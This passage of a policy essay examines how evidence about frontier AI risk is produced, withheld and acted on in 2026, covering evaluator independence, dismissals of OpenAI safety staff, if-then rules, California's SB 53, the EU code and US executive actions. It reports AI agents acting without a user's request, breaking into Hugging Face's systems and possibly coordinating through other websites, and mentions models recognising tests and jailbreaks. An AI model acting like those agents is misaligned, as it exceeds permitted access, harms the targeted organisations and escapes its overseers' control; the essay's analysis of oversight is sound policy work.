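The wording does make AI sound as if it came from nowhere. But elsewhere the panel discusses developers' legal accountability and identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm from AI-driven persuasion. Salvaggio quotes the passage on persuasion with approval. The EU's law is also evidence against a strong version of the argument. Its definition does not say that people set the objectives either, yet other articles of the law impose detailed duties on the companies that provide AI systems.

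Definitions have a clearer effect when they determine whether something counts as a danger. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which they defined as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Seven months later, the UN panel found the risk factors for loss of control in the Hugging Face breach, but its definition does not require that control be hard to regain. Hugging Face cut the agents off, so the breach falls outside the narrower February definition. An official who compared only the two conclusions would think the experts had changed their minds, but part of the change came from the different definitions.

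## Who produces the evidence and who may see it

An expert panel can only summarise evidence that someone has produced and agreed to share. Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the developers' own safety teams. Some of the rest comes from outside groups such as METR and government testing centres such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States. People often call METR and the government centres independent, but an evaluator that is free of one kind of pressure can still be exposed to another.

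### Four ways an evaluator can depend on others

An evaluator needs money, access to the system and permission to publish, and it usually reports to someone. A funder influences which studies take place. A developer that controls access limits what a study can find, and whoever controls publication decides which findings others see. Whoever the evaluator reports to can redirect the work, replace the staff or rewrite the summary.

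| Evaluator | Money | Access to the system | Permission to publish | Line of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The fullest of the four | The developer decides | The developer's executives |
| METR | Donors and some public money | Developers invite it | Developers approve the use of confidential evidence | Its own leadership |
| AISI | The UK government | Developers agree to it | AISI publishes a selection | A government department |
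| CAISSI | The US government | Developers agree to it | It stopped publishing reports in 2026 | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |

A developer's own team sees the most evidence, but the public learns only what the company chooses or has to disclose. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. The senator knew to ask because outside researchers had investigated the agents' use of a German wiki.

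Officials learn less from even a good test when the developer can withhold the findings. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a study that raised no alarm cut the chance of danger from 5% to about 1%. Now suppose that the developer blocks publication of half of all alarms. When officials hear of no alarm, the chance of danger is still about 3%, because the study may have raised an alarm that the developer blocked.

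METR has gone furthest in avoiding dependence on developers' money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include foundations, AISI and, through a small contract, the European AI Office. But AI companies give it a large amount of free access to their models, which they could withdraw. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told The Decoder that these employees "know where the bodies are buried". Such donors may well want more scrutiny, but many also own shares that could lose value after an unfavourable audit.

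METR still needs developers' consent for access and publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used. METR has nonetheless published unwelcome conclusions in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But readers can't check a conclusion based on evidence a company has removed, and a company that dislikes a review doesn't have to give METR access again.

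An evaluator can make these limits easier to see by stating its terms in advance. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, METR set out the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. Anyone can compare that list with what OpenAI later allowed. Evaluators also have a stronger claim to access under European rules. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026).

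AISI has far more money than CAISSI and is part of the UK's technology department, so it ultimately answers to a minister. In 2024 it said it would publish a selection of its results but keep its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. AISI also helps fund METR, so agreement between the two is not wholly independent evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on people inside a company to explain its systems and tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and that another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on it. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead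 OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. OpenAI insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not made the specific violations public.

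The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in separate posts. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the company within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

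Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

The two accounts conflict most directly on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies with their dates, which need not reveal the sensitive information. Wang's case counts against the simplest version of the researchers' account, that OpenAI was punishing contact with METR, because the reason she reports is unrelated to METR. But outsiders can't check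 OpenAI's account either without details from the company.

The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know what they may share have a reason to tell METR less. Korbak and his co-signatories asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside groups. They also asked it to keep its chief executive Sam Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Evaluators would then depend less on any one contact, though OpenAI could still withdraw their access.

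### CAISSI and the White House

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) described the state of CAISSI in November. The centre still had no permanent head and no longer published its reports. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

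The centre had lacked stable leadership all year. A director appointed in April lasted only days, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of its parent institute has since also been acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce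 Department were the reason for bringing CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

Critics fear that this arrangement will politicise the findings. The White House has chosen to promote American AI and to rely on companies to regulate themselves, so an alarming test result could embarrass it. Officials who answer to the White House may soften or withhold such a result without being ordered to. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would fill these posts.

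Others think a centre closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though its own agencies had reportedly approved it, which gives this argument some support. Testers with direct access to the decision-makers might at least have been able to explain what their approval covered.

Nobody has produced an example of the White House altering a CAISI finding. The reports had stopped by August, before the planned move but after the invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, so the dates don't show whether the White House was involved. Both sides could be right, since the centre could gain influence and lose freedom at the same time. Public reports would help outsiders judge by showing whether the centre criticised models from favoured companies. The US car safety regulator, which the Associated Press offers as a comparison,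 runs its own crash tests and publishes the data.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results private. A full report on a cyberattack test might include the instructions that got a model to break into a network, which criminals could copy. Developers hand over unreleased models and details of how they work, and might leave a voluntary scheme if competitors could see that information. Classified tests can also reveal which software flaws a spy agency knows about. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to pass.

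Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Hong and colleagues published enough about their biology trial for readers to see how easily it could have missed a real effect. If a government had run the same trial in secret and announced only that AI gave no significant help, the result would have sounded much more reassuring than it was. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials apply a secret test equally to every company.

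In 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy requested records of the US government's framework for evaluating frontier models, and sued to get them. In September the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that readers could learn little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that when only a few powerful people in government and industry know the criteria, the result is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as avoidable mistakes.

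The reasons for secrecy are strong for attack instructions and test questions but much weaker for facts about procedure, such as who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object. The pass mark is a harder case. Disclosing it would let a developer adjust a model to finish just below the danger level, but keeping it secret stops developers from preparing and the public from judging whether it is sensible.

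Nobody can tell from the released pages which of these the redactions cover. In a US records case, a judge may check by reading the unredacted pages in private. Agencies could also show full results to reviewers with security clearances, or publish them once the developer has fixed the flaws.

### What commenters cite to regulators

Public comments give regulators evidence that anyone can read. US agencies that propose a rule usually have to invite comments and consider them. Many researchers worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. One form is information capture, in which companies gain influence by submitting more technical material than anyone else can.

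In November 2026, Tran and colleagues tested whether this happens in comments on AI. They chose 40 federal dockets (proposed rules or requests for information) that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed duplicates from mass campaigns and attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, which left 2,664 comments.

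The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations and compared its output with documents they had marked up by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 means it found every citation and invented none. The researchers then sorted commenters into six types and sources into four: research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.

Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary widely. In simplified form it is:

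ln *μ* = 1.389 + *b* + 1.261*L* + *u* + *v*

Here *μ* is the expected number of citations, and *b* depends on the type of commenter, with businesses set to zero. *L* is the natural logarithm of the comment's word count, minus the average. *u* allows for organisations that often cite a lot, and *v* for dockets that attract many citations. A business comment of typical length therefore has about four citations (e^1.389). For universities *b* is 0.876, which multiplies that figure by 2.4.

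| Commenter | Citations at equal length, relative to businesses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 |

Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4 (2^1.261), so a business comment would have to be twice as long as a university's to cite as many sources. In a second model, which separated sources by type, universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources at over three times the business rate.

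Preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed, made up 41.9% of the citations to research (1,867 of 4,451). The raw share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but the type of commenter made no significant difference in a model that adjusted for length and for differences between organisations and dockets. By the time of the study, journals or conferences had published 43.5% of the preprints.

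Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of 779 commenters, 56% did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Among citations to research, 40% of those from universities were to their own work, compared with 16% of those from businesses. These figures contradict the suggestion in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses stood out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64% of their self-citations, compared with 38.5% for universities.

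These results count against one version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical references. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. Their data can't show whether capture happens in other ways. Companies also lobby, testify to Congress and speak to the press, and their greatest advantage may be test results that they never cite because nobody else has seen them.

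The study also didn't measure whether regulators believed the comments or changed anything because of them. It cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they referred to comments. Counting citations also doesn't show how good the sources are or why the commenter used them.

For the same reason, the study's data do not fully support its use of Pielke's roles. Tran and colleagues interpret civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite few. But the researchers did not record which options each comment supported, and a campaign group could cite 50 varied sources in favour of a single ban.

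### A clearinghouse for audits

About six weeks before the Associated Press story appeared, Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia proposed a federal clearinghouse for AI audits in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They object that developers either evaluate their own systems or choose who does. The clearinghouse would accredit and oversee private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

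The plan deals best with auditors' financial dependence on developers, because they would no longer need to please a developer to get paid or hired again. An experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, provides good evidence that this can matter. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking AI auditors' work would be much harder, because there is no agreed measure of whether a model is misaligned, whereas inspectors in Gujarat already knew how to measure smoke from a chimney.

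Access would improve less, since joining would be optional for developers. California's audit laws could give them a reason to join if the state accepted the clearinghouse's audits. The plan's four main recommendations don't cover permission to publish. Unless the clearinghouse made publication a condition of joining, a well-paid and well-chosen auditor could still find a serious problem that the public never heard about.

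The plan's most awkward point is that the government would oversee the clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. But private auditors would write the findings, so an administration that wanted to suppress one would have to threaten the auditor's accreditation or future work. That is harder to do quietly than editing a report by its own staff.

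Other proposals would reduce different dependencies. A plan in Tech Policy Press would pool money for assessors in a fund that an independent organisation could run. This would avoid government control but give nobody the power to demand access. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with companies for staff. The centre would serve the Commerce Department, so it could relieve CAISI's shortage of money and expertise, but the proposal leaves open who may publish the results.

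## From findings to government action

Even if a clearinghouse published every audit, officials would still have to decide what to do about the results. Governments can prepare for that decision with two kinds of rule. One requires companies to produce or reveal evidence that officials would otherwise lack. The other, an if-then rule, is an advance agreement that a specified finding will trigger a specified action. By late 2026, California, the EU and the US federal government had all tried some version of these rules.

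### Laws that make evidence appear

Seventeen researchers had asked for strong evidence before governments passed laws that would commit them to a particular approach. In July 2025, many of those researchers proposed ways for governments to get that evidence sooner. Four of their proposals deal with information that companies have, or could get, but outsiders can't.

Governments can encourage or require testing before release. The researchers wanted developers to work with outside testers, and wanted both to publish the test conditions. These include how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, whether they were free to report bad results, and how the developer used the results in deciding whether to release the model. The last item is the most useful to officials, because a test that could not have affected that decision only records the risk.

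Disclosure laws apply to information developers already have. In a 2024 transparency index, most of the 14 large developers scored poorly on telling the public how they reduced risks. Many laws require companies to share such information only with a government. The researchers wanted companies to publish much of it, because journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to find harms.

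Developers reveal even less about how people use their models after release. A government can collect reports of harm in a database, as the United States does for cyber incidents, but the law has to define who must report, what counts as an adverse event, and who receives the reports. In 2025 nobody had settled any of these for AI. The definition of an adverse event caused trouble in California in 2026.

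Governments can also protect outside researchers. Measuring how well a model's safeguards work often requires getting round them, which many companies' terms of service forbid. Researchers who do this may lose access to the model or face a lawsuit. A "safe harbour" would protect people who follow agreed rules and report flaws responsibly. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one.

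Each of these measures can produce a finding that nobody acts on. The same researchers therefore repeated their 2024 call to decide in advance how to respond to particular findings, as governments already do in fiscal policy and disaster planning.

### Writing an if-then rule

US unemployment insurance contains an if-then rule. A state must extend benefits when the share of insured workers claiming them reaches 5% and is at least 120% of its average for the same season in the previous two years. Officials therefore don't have to argue during a recession about whether it is bad enough to justify an extension.

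Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for such rules in AI in 2024, while he was at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He later joined Anthropic. In his account, a developer commits to having specific safeguards in place if a model gains a specific dangerous ability, and to delaying release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that users couldn't easily get that help. Someone who doubts that the ability will appear gives up little by accepting this rule, because it restricts nothing unless the ability does appear.

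A rule that officials could apply needs more detail than that. Here is an invented one for cyberattack:

If a new frontier model, tested without its safeguards, completes a simulated attack on a company's network in at least three of 20 attempts, its developer must restrict access to vetted security firms within 48 hours of the result. The head of the national testing centre decides whether the result is valid.

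| Part | In this rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model can break into a company's network by itself | The danger takes another form, such as many agents working together |
| Measure | 20 attempts at a simulated attack, without safeguards | Testers use poor tools, or the model recognises the test |
| Threshold | Three successes | It is set in the wrong place, or every new model soon passes it |
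| Action | Only vetted security firms may use the model | The weights are already public, or no law supports the order |
| Deadline | 48 hours after the result | The test finishes after the release |
| Who decides | The head of the testing centre | The post is vacant, or a superior intervenes |

A rule triggered by at least three successes in 20 attempts depends more on chance than its wording suggests. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts will trigger it about 79% of the time. If testers with poor tools can get only a 10% success rate out of the same model, the chance falls to 32%. A much weaker model, with a true rate of 5%, would still trigger the rule 7.5% of the time.

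Developers could also exploit chance by making trivial changes to a model and resubmitting it until it passes. A model that passes 20% of the time has about an even chance of passing at least once in three tries. The rule could prevent this by counting all attempts together. It also needs to state what would end the restriction, such as safeguards holding up against a fixed number of expert attacks. Otherwise, the developer will have to negotiate an end to it.

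Rules like this can work badly in unforeseen circumstances. If a rival had already published the weights of an equally capable model, restricting this one would achieve little. The head of the centre could therefore be allowed to waive the action, provided they publish their reasons within a few days. This would make the response somewhat slower and less certain, but officials would have to explain inaction, which they rarely have to do now.

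### California from the veto to SB 53

According to Lawfare, a legal news site, California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to undergo outside audits and have a way to shut their models down, and would have made them liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he wanted an analysis of where AI was heading. In the expert report that followed in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would choose how to manage their risks but disclose what they did, and outsiders would be able to check.

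The legislature already had a successor bill, SB 53, by the same author. In its analysis of the September 2025 version, the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations, with a "very light-touch approach". Governor of California (2025) counts 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies in the state, so even a light state law reaches much of the industry. The law adopted the recommendations on disclosure more fully than those on checking:

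| Recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | Requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Report adverse events | Requires reports to the state's emergency office, under a narrow definition |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who assess critical safety risks |
| Use third-party assessments | Requires large developers to say how far outsiders took part, but requires no audit |
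| Protect outside researchers | Contains no safe harbour |
| Keep the law's coverage up to date | Has a state department recommend changes to the legislature each year |

The law's critics focused on its missing checks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies were complying. The state also can't correct the law quickly. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update its definitions, but the final version leaves that to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) explainer *California's SB 53*.

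One of those definitions failed within a year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Senator Wiener told Pho's outlet that the governor should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would probably have covered the breach, because it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident that increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. It might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI had overlooked warnings from its own staff and tools.

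*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI may want a stronger law partly because it would also bind its competitors.

### Carnegie's review after a year

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), in which 13 writers explain how to carry out laws like SB 53. They called SB 53 a "critical first step" and noted that New York and Illinois had adopted similar frameworks. But they found that California needed more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The state also had to settle basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

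The review is a guide to implementation, so it is weak evidence that SB 53 has made AI any safer. Its writers also had ties to the law. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-writer, had helped to write the 2025 California report. When SB 53 passed, Singer also co-wrote a commentary, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), which presented the law as a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and a third writer now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. Their knowledge of the law is useful, but other people would need to test its effects.

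California had already begun to add checks. In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405, which created the registry of auditors, and ordered agencies to fast-track both it and SB 813, a new law on independent organisations that verify AI systems. Both bills dated from 2025. On 16 November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

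Two days later, the Governor of California released proposals that went much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing from training onwards. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. SB 1047 had also included outside checks and a shutdown mechanism. Alondra Nelson, one of the seventeen researchers who had called for strong evidence in 2024, was among the four outside experts who advised on the proposals. The breach gave supporters of a shutdown order a concrete case, though it didn't prove that such an order would work.

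### The EU's code and its scientific panel

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how. Signing is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

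Under the safety chapter, each company should write something close to its own if-then rules. The company defines levels of risk in measurable terms, says which safeguards each level requires, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It should proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it has to send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. SB 53 also lets companies write their own thresholds and requires them to follow what they write, but it gives California none of the Commission's powers to test or restrict a model.

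Under the Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also start the process. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must include facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate the model and, if it finds a serious risk, restrict it.

An alert gives the Commission a finding, but the Act sets no deadline for acting on one, and the Commission may decide to do nothing. A fixed threshold would be faster and harder to ignore. But the panel can warn of a danger that nobody has written a test for, such as hundreds of agents organising an attack on a message board.

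Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act and that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. The Commission could enforce these reporting duties only from 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. Herbosch warns that the law may not cover future incidents. One likely gap is models that companies use only internally, because the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model.

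### What led to Executive Order 14409

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and reported that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute then provided independent evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

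The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve responded by calling an urgent meeting with heads of financial companies, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI soon released a model with similar abilities, which made it harder to treat the problem as limited to one company. Mythos also sped up the White House's existing work on AI policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The president's chief of staff met Dario Amodei in April.

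Evidence that the government needed to act did not settle what it should do. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, suggested licensing models as regulators approve medicines, but technology companies and other officials objected. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May at a ceremony with company leaders, but the White House withdrew the order at the last minute after executives and senior advisers raised concerns. A leaked draft had provided for 90 days' government access to new models, while the order Trump signed on 2 June provided for up to 30. CSIS thinks this was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others worried about slowing the industry.

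The White House gave agencies 60 days to develop the order's classified cyberattack test and set a threshold for the National Security Agency to apply. Developers whose models cross the threshold may then give the government early access and work with it to choose their first outside partners. The scheme is voluntary and rules out licensing, so crossing the threshold has no compulsory consequence, and the government gains no power to delay a release if it finds something alarming.

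The order may have changed little for the companies, since most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models. It may matter more for cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and to help rural hospitals, small banks and utilities get better security tools. These steps are useful whether or not the benchmark works. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

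Ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described this as the kind of licensing that the order had disavowed. This time the government acted, set an immediate deadline and put a department in charge, but it published no finding or threshold. Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The government had not published its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out.

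The export controls were also a poor match for the danger. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times that they were "very poorly suited" to the purpose because they kept allied governments from using the models for defence. The European Commission had only recently gained access. If officials had agreed on a response in advance, they might have exempted such users.

### What led to the White House accord

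The voluntary accord of 29 September followed a summer of incidents. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers events involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all of which signed it. Other pressures make it hard to isolate the effect of the incidents. Congressional elections were five weeks away, voters in both parties opposed new data centres, and Amodei had been calling for slower development. The day before the meeting, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

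The accord asks each company to set up internal controls, which outside auditors would check, and also provides for board oversight, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It also includes protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee the effort, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

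Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Under the accord, the steps may later become law, but it specifies no finding that would lead to legislation or delay a model's release. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. An auditor can still discover a broken control under the accord, but the company's own board decides whether to fix it.

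### How often findings get a response

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies and governments act on outside tests. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation groups, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

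Most of those findings didn't describe a danger traceable to a particular model or company. The researchers kept 211 that did and that might also count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

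Governments did no better. The researchers documented some policy use for 40 of the 211 findings (19%) and binding action in only one case.

These figures cover only the public record. Companies may fix problems without announcing it, since publicly crediting an outside tester means admitting that their own tests missed something. If companies had privately fixed 65 of the 154 findings, just over half of the significant findings would have had a response. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the real number of private fixes is closer to zero or to 154. The sample also omits warnings that testers gave only in private, which companies may have handled better or worse.

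The result also depends on the criteria, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse it. Deciding whether a risk is significant or a response is proportionate takes judgement, and another team might decide differently. If a stricter team rejected 60 of the 154 unanswered findings as minor, the share without a response would fall only from 86% to 79%, because the rejected findings would also be removed from the total. The team would have to reject 130 of the 154 to bring the share below half.

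Counting findings separately may also mislead. Several teams can report the same weakness, which one repair can fix. A finding about a model that the company has already replaced may need no response. But a company can also announce a safeguard that doesn't work, and the study would need a follow-up test to detect this.

The single case of binding action is hard to interpret without knowing what governments could have done. For most of the period, few governments had the power to order a change to a model, and the EU's enforcement powers began only in the last month the study covers. For many findings, a repair is also more appropriate than a law. It is also hard to tell whether an evaluation led to a decision. Executive Order 14409 cites no evaluation, although Britain's test of Mythos had already come out. An official who does cite a test may have already made the decision.

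Casper argued in 2025 for rules that force companies to produce evidence, and the Belfer Center researchers recommend going further. They compare AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and favour formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A modest version would require a company to answer each serious finding within, say, 30 days by fixing the problem, disputing it or explaining why it accepts the risk. A regulator could receive the details in confidence. This would also show in how many of the 154 cases without a public response the company had responded privately.

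### Which evidence went with action

The cases in this table suggest why some evidence led to action sooner than the rest.

| Case | Pending decision | Visible event | Proposal already available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Sign or veto the bill | None | The bill | Veto |
| SB 53, 2025 | Sign or veto the bill | None | Expert report and bill | Disclosure law |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | How to prepare for Mythos | Mythos announcement | Policy work under way | Voluntary testing |
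| Restriction of Fable 5, June 2026 | Whether to leave the model open to the public | Claimed jailbreak | None designed for the purpose | 18 days of export controls |
| California's audit laws, September 2026 | Sign or veto the bills | Hugging Face breach | Bills from 2025 | Auditor registry and verification scheme |
| White House accord, September 2026 | What to agree at the meeting | A summer of incidents | Companies' existing practices | Voluntary audits |

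In all six cases, it mattered that someone had to sign, refuse or announce something by a certain date and could use evidence that arrived before then. The California report had an advantage because the governor had asked for it and a bill was ready to include its recommendations. Even a careful test report lacks that advantage if it describes a weakness without connecting it to anyone's decision.

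Visible events speed up government action but don't determine what form it takes. Mythos prompted the White House to act within eight weeks, and within about four months of the breach California had proposed powers like those its governor had vetoed in 2024. Governments mostly adopted measures that were already available, which in Washington meant practices that companies had accepted. When nothing suitable was available in June, officials used export law. The political scientist John Kingdon described a similar pattern in 1984, in which policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political moment coincide.

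The strength of the evidence influenced government action less than researchers might hope. The most forceful federal action rested on one company's claim, while carefully documented findings usually led to no binding action. But six cases can't establish a cause. Five were included because somebody acted, and other visible incidents surely changed no policy. SB 1047 had a deadline and a finished proposal and still failed, so those features aren't enough without political support.

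If governments mainly respond to events, they will neglect dangers that give no public warning, and may adopt a poor proposal because it was already prepared. An if-then rule can settle beforehand what a government will do and under what conditions. Its advocates still have to persuade a government to adopt it while nothing seems wrong.

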